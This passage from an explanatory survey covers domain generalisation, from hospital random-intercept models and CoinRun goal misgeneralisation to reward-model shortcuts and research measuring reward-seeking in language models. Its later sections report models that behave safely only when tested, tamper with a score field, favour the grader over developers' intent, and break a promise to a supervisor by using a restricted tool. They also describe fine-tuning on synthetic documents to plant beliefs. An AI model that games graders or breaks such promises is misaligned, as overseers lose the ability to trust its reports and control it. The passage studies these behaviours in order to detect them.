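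If the developer has labelled the wrong feature, balancing the groups doesn't help. A set balanced by background may still contain a correlation between the label and the camera, which the retrained layer can then use.

### Modelling how domains differ

All these methods assume that some features have the same relation to the label in every domain. This assumption fails if the domain affects the label directly, as when Mount Sinai labelled X-rays as pneumonia more liberally than NIH did. In such a case, no representation of the lungs makes the label independent of the hospital.

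Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, keep the difference between domains and model it. Their main example is a neural version of a random-intercept model, which statisticians have long used for data from many schools or clinics. For a yes-or-no label, it can take the form

$$P(Y=1 \mid x, \gamma_e) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta^\top f(x) + \gamma_e)}}, \qquad \gamma_e \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

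The network $f$ and the weights $\beta$ are the same in all domains. The intercept $\gamma_e$ moves all the predictions in domain $e$ up or down, as a more liberal labelling rule would. Training looks for the $f$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ that maximise

$$\sum_e \log \int \Big(\prod_{i \in e} P(y_i \mid x_i, \gamma)\Big)\, \phi_\sigma(\gamma)\, d\gamma,$$

where $\phi_\sigma$ is the density of the intercepts. The product is inside the integral because all the examples from one hospital share an intercept.

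A new hospital's intercept is unknown, so the model averages its prediction over the possible values. If an image's score $\beta^\top f(x)$ is 2 and hospitals don't differ, the probability of pneumonia is 88%. If the intercepts have a standard deviation of 2, it is about 78%. The more likely label stays the same, because this averaging never moves a probability across 50%. For two-class problems, the model's advantage at prediction time is therefore better calibrated probabilities. It may also learn better features, since the intercepts can account for differences between hospitals that the network would otherwise have to capture.

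The explicit model aims for low average risk over new domains drawn from the same population, not low worst-case risk. With enough random domains and a sufficiently flexible network, ERM would approach the same predictor, so the explicit model mainly reduces the number of domains needed, though it still needs a fair number. Even if a researcher knew each hospital's intercept exactly, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ would run from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three hospitals, and from 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate with thirty.

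In Slavutsky and Blei's simulations, where the domain shifted the label directly, the model came close to the best possible risk, while ERM, IRM and V-REx did much worse. It also had the highest accuracy and lowest log loss on four tests of whether molecules are biologically active, with groups of similar molecules as domains. On one of these tests its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 64.9% for ERM and 72.8% for the best invariance method. But that accuracy was the same in every run to three decimal places, as it would be if the model always predicted the more common class. A constant forecast with the same accuracy would have a log loss of 0.39, slightly better than the model's 0.43. The other methods may have done worse only because they overfitted.

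The model's assumptions can also fail. It assumes that the inputs are independent of the intercept, but Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from almost any X-ray. It also assumes that domains differ only by a constant shift. A single intercept can't represent a change in a feature's effect, such as when colour predicts one label in some domains and the opposite label in others. Slavutsky and Blei suggest extending the model to such cases.

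Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, have a different objection to strict invariance. They accept that stable features exist but argue that using only these features limits performance. Let $X_s$ be the stable features and $X_u$ the unstable ones, such as the raw brightness values of a scan. If $X_u$ adds information in every domain, then in each domain $e$

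$$H_e(Y \mid X_s, X_u) < H(Y \mid X_s),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains, and also the lowest log loss that any predictor can reach.

The inequality is correct, but it compares stable features with the best predictor for each domain. On ColoredMNIST's target domain, the best predictor would use the reversed colour rule, which can't be learned without target data. The result doesn't show that one fixed predictor should use unstable features. Whether it should depends on whether some of the information they add is also useful in new domains, which Diaz and colleagues tested experimentally.

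Their task was segmentation, which means outlining organs, vessels or tumours in three-dimensional scans. The stable features came from a frozen network trained entirely on synthetic scans, so that its output would change little with the scanner or type of imaging. The segmentation model received these features together with the raw scan. At each training step, the researchers hid a random selection of the inputs so that the model couldn't rely on brightness alone. The table gives Dice scores on validation scans. A Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline and has a maximum of 100.

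| Change between domains | Stable features only | Both, nothing hidden | Both, best rate of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 52.2 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Heart, milder to severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, new contrast phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate, new clinical sites | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

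Adding the raw scan without hiding anything lowered the score in three of the six cases, as one would expect if the model had learned a shortcut. With hiding, adding the scan to the stable features raised the score in every case, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. On the test scans, the method ranked first in four of the six cases and raised the score for abdominal organs from 57.4 with ERM to 67.5. With only five training patients, it raised that score from 5.4 to 53.4.

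The method needs no domain labels, and the training scans for abdominal organs were all CT. The variation came from the synthetic scans used to train the frozen network, so it depends on the designers' judgement of how real scans differ. If a new scanner changes images in a way the designers did not simulate, the features meant to be stable may change too, and hiding part of the input during training would not correct for that.

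## Agents and language models trained on a limited set of environments

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Developers use RL to train game-playing agents and to further train language models that have already learned to predict text. A domain in RL can be a level of a game, a type of task, or a group of people whose ratings supply the reward. RL researchers usually call the first two "environments".

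An agent has a policy, which maps observations to actions, in place of a predictor. If $J^e(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in domain $e$, ordinary training maximises the average of $J^e(\pi)$ over the source domains. As with ERM, this average doesn't show whether the policy relies on something that will change in other domains. The sampling theory, which assumes that domains are drawn independently from one distribution, fits game levels better than hospitals because a program can generate levels that way.

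The analogy is weaker in other respects. A label gives the right answer for an input, whereas a reward only shows how well the chosen action turned out, so an agent that never turns back can't learn whether turning back would have been better. The data also depend on the agent's behavior, so a level has no fixed distribution $P^e(X,Y)$. For example, an agent that always runs to the right meets few of the situations that a more hesitant agent gets into. Finally, penalties such as those of IRMv1 and V-REx can't detect that a policy pursues the wrong goal if it earns full reward on every training level, because they have no differences between levels to compare.

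### Procgen and the number of levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games for measuring how well agents generalise. A random seed determines each level's layout, appearance and starting positions. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test, in which an agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays levels drawn from the full distribution. The agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode. Leading algorithms of the time, such as PPO, did significantly worse on the test levels than on the training levels in all 16 games.

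As with hospitals, 25 million steps on 200 levels provide only 200 observations of how levels differ. If 1% of levels contain some unusual obstacle, a random set of 200 levels has a 13% chance of including none of them, and a set of 500 has a 0.7% chance. Comparisons are also cleaner than in many image experiments because the total number of steps is fixed. Doubling the number of levels halves the steps spent on each, so an improvement on new levels can't come from more experience.

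Procgen's test levels come from the same generator as its training levels. If the generator always puts the goal in the same place, a perfect test score doesn't show whether the agent has learned to look for the goal or just to go to that place.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always next to a wall at the right end. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent dies or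 gets stuck.

The later paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes the problem with two reward functions. $R$ is 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and $R'$ is 1 when it first reaches the right end. They are equal on every training level, so no amount of training on such levels can show which one the designer meant. This is harder than ColoredMNIST because the coin's position never varies in training.

The experiment in *CoinRun* used 100,000 training levels, 500 times as many as Procgen's easy mode. After 200 million steps, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The baseline agent got it that often because a coin is often on the way to the wall. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

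For a different baseline, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, which it couldn't be looking for. Even agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level in training missed it less often than this baseline implied. The coin may therefore have influenced them, though much less than the wall did.

Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became rarer as they made the training levels more diverse by moving the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with different ranges of coin positions. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

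A rough calculation suggests why a little variation can be enough. In *CoinRun*, the standard agent missed the moved coin in about 41% of levels, including those in which it died or got stuck. If the designer moved the coin at random in 5% of training levels, an agent that ran to the wall would lose the reward on at most about 2% of all levels. An agent that looks for the coin can avoid this small loss without losing reward on other levels. On ColoredMNIST, by contrast, the invariant rule is less accurate on the source domains, so ordinary training tends to select against it. The calculation doesn't show whether an RL algorithm would learn to avoid a 2% loss within its training budget.

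This success also depends on the spurious feature having few dimensions. Varying essentially one thing, the coin's position, is enough to separate the coin from the wall, and someone had already identified position as the problem. A designer who added thousands of levels with new colours, enemies and platforms, but left the coin at the end, would have increased diversity by most measures without separating $R$ from $R'$.

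*CoinRun* also tested an agent that kept learning on the test levels without receiving any reward there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end. Like domain adaptation, the method needs access to the test levels, where the agent can observe that the coin and the wall are no longer together.

Choosing varied training tasks for language-model agents is now a practical problem. One approach represents each task's description or code as a vector, starts with the most central task, and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already selected. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that this captures surface differences, and that designers should choose tasks by the general abilities needed to solve them. Choosing by ability may teach more skills, but it wouldn't necessarily have helped in CoinRun, where two levels can require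 quite different abilities and still both have the coin at the right end. To expose a wrong goal, the selection has to include tasks where pursuing that goal earns a different reward from pursuing the right one.

### Shortcuts in reward models

For a game, a program can compute the reward. For an open question put to a language model, there is often no program that can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

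$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r$ is the score that the reward model assigns. If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The reward model will use whatever helps predict raters' choices. Longer answers often contain more of what the user needs, and a hurried rater may also take length as a sign of effort. Raters may also favour an answer that agrees with an opinion stated in the question. Length and agreement add information about raters' choices and are easier to detect than correctness, which encourages the reward model to use them as shortcuts.

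Using the reward model then makes the shortcut matter more. Suppose $r$ equals an answer's quality plus half its length, where quality and length are independent and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its quality is on average 2.24 standard deviations above the mean and its length is 1.12 above. Selecting by quality alone would have given 2.51 and 0. Training a language model to maximise $r$ can increase length further, because the model can learn to write padding that was rare in the answers people rated. The training itself produces the target domain, so human ratings collected beforehand cannot be a random sample of it.

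Groups of raters could serve as domains for an invariance method. Suppose that raters in one group choose an answer one unit longer than an equally good alternative 73% of the time, while raters in another group ignore length and choose it 50% of the time. Comparing the groups shows that the effect of length varies. If every group prefers long answers to the same degree, the comparison can't distinguish this shared bias from a preference for quality, however many groups there are.

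Even in the favourable case, IRM's exact constraint rejects a representation that contains only quality. Suppose a one-point advantage in quality has the same effect in both groups when answers are equally long, and differences in length have a standard deviation of 1. An answer that is one point better then wins 73% of the time in the group that ignores length, but only about 70% of the time in the other group, because differences in length sometimes outweigh quality. The constraint requires the relation between quality and choice to be the same in both groups, so the representation fails it. Under a causal account, the test is whether changing the length alone would change the score, which avoids this problem.

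To keep a reward model from scoring answers by their length, a developer can write pairs of answers that differ only in length and train the model to score them equally. This is like changing the background of a training photograph while keeping its label, and it has the same weaknesses. For example, some of the length may be useful, since a complete answer to a hard question usually takes more words than an incomplete one.

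Shortcuts also arise when the score comes from a fixed metric. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied language models in four controlled tasks with small loopholes in their scoring. The models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic metric, and to alter a score field they could reach. In some cases the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, so developers can't assume that later training on better tasks will undo them.

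### When varied training favours the wrong rule

Varied levels solved the problem in CoinRun because running to the wall failed on some of them. But working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which is an unwanted rule for a language model, never fails in training because every training task has a grader. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as unit tests, a reward model or a person.

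Let $I$ be the policy of doing what the developer intends and $G$ the policy of doing whatever the grader rewards, and suppose the model can carry out both perfectly. Then in every source domain

$$J^e(G) \ge J^e(I),$$

with equality where the grader rewards exactly what the developer intended. New domains can't reverse this inequality, because the grader computes $J^e$. A rule can thus be invariant across all source domains and still not be the one the developer wanted. The spurious combinations that pass IRM's test in two domains are less stubborn, since a suitable third domain exposes them. $G$ passes in any number of training domains and may fail only where nobody is grading or where the grader can't detect a bad result.

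Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common during RL, and tests it on several RL pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward.

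A simple count shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts divided equally among $N$ tasks. On each task, the model tries some narrow trick that works only there in 5% of its attempts. It tries reasoning about the grader in 0.1% of attempts on all tasks, and this always works. Reasoning about the grader then earns a reward 100 times, whatever $N$ is. With ten tasks, each narrow trick earns a reward 500 times. With a hundred tasks, each has only 1,000 attempts and its trick earns a reward 50 times. If $q$ is the initial rate of a narrow trick and $p$ that of the general strategy, the general strategy gets more reinforcement when

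$$N > \frac{q}{p},$$

which is 50 here. The count covers only the start of training, before either behaviour becomes common.

*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a mathematical toy model. Reward-seeking could dominate after training even if it was unlikely beforehand, but the less likely it was, the more varied the training had to be. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between reward-seeking dominating and not dominating was roughly a straight line. The boundary in the count is exactly straight, because a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many tasks.

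The argument compares general strategies with narrow ones, and seeking reward is only one general strategy. Reading the instructions carefully, checking one's work and trying to do what the user wants also help on nearly every task, so varied training should favour them over narrow tricks too. Which general strategy gains most depends on how common each was at the start and how often the graders are wrong. If graders reward the wrong thing on 2% of tasks, $G$ earns reward on those tasks and $I$ does not. If graders are never wrong, $G$ and $I$ earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither. Better graders therefore remove an advantage of $G$ that adding tasks would not, though they don't penalise $G$.

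### Measuring reward-seeking

On ordinary tasks, a model that follows $G$ behaves like one that follows $I$. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

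Such examples are not a reliable measure, because a model may recognise the stray text as a test and answer accordingly. It may also act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that on tests for this behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The models therefore took such actions in some transcripts without reasoning openly about the grader.

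They therefore change what the model believes through training instead of through the prompt:

1. Generate thousands of synthetic news articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one coding style, such as list comprehensions, while another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite style, explicit loops.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
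3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

With $f$ for the style, $\neg f$ for its opposite, $G$ now for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences. The documents serve the same purpose as moving the coin, because they create a situation in which the grader's preferences differ from the other party's.

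The second party is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law and changed its coding style. Without a direct conflict between the leadership's wishes and the law, the same change could have meant that the model was following the law rather than the leadership.

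Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between users, leadership and the fictional law changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described would have shown up in those gaps too.

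They also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise for each behaviour that the documents said the grader rewarded. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite behaviour.

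| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages can mislead near 0 and 100, so the paper mainly uses log-odds for its coding results. The gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, so the increase is not an effect of the percentage scale. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. This would affect both columns, which is a reason to rely on the gap rather than on either rate alone.

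Two checks support the measure. The researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks. The researchers also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. Its average grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

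Højmark and colleagues expect that wider training distributions won't be enough to solve the problem because, as the inequality implies, a capable reward-seeker scores as well as a model that does what its developers intend. Their experiment is evidence that reward-seeking grew during one run, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause, because the late checkpoints had received more training of every kind. The run also lacked the safety training that a released model would have, so the 87% is not an estimate of how o3 behaves for its users.

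In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways for this result to show which condition was missing. A direct test of the prediction about variety would train copies of one model on ten, a hundred and a thousand tasks, with the same amount of computation and the same rate of grader errors, and measure the grader gap in each.
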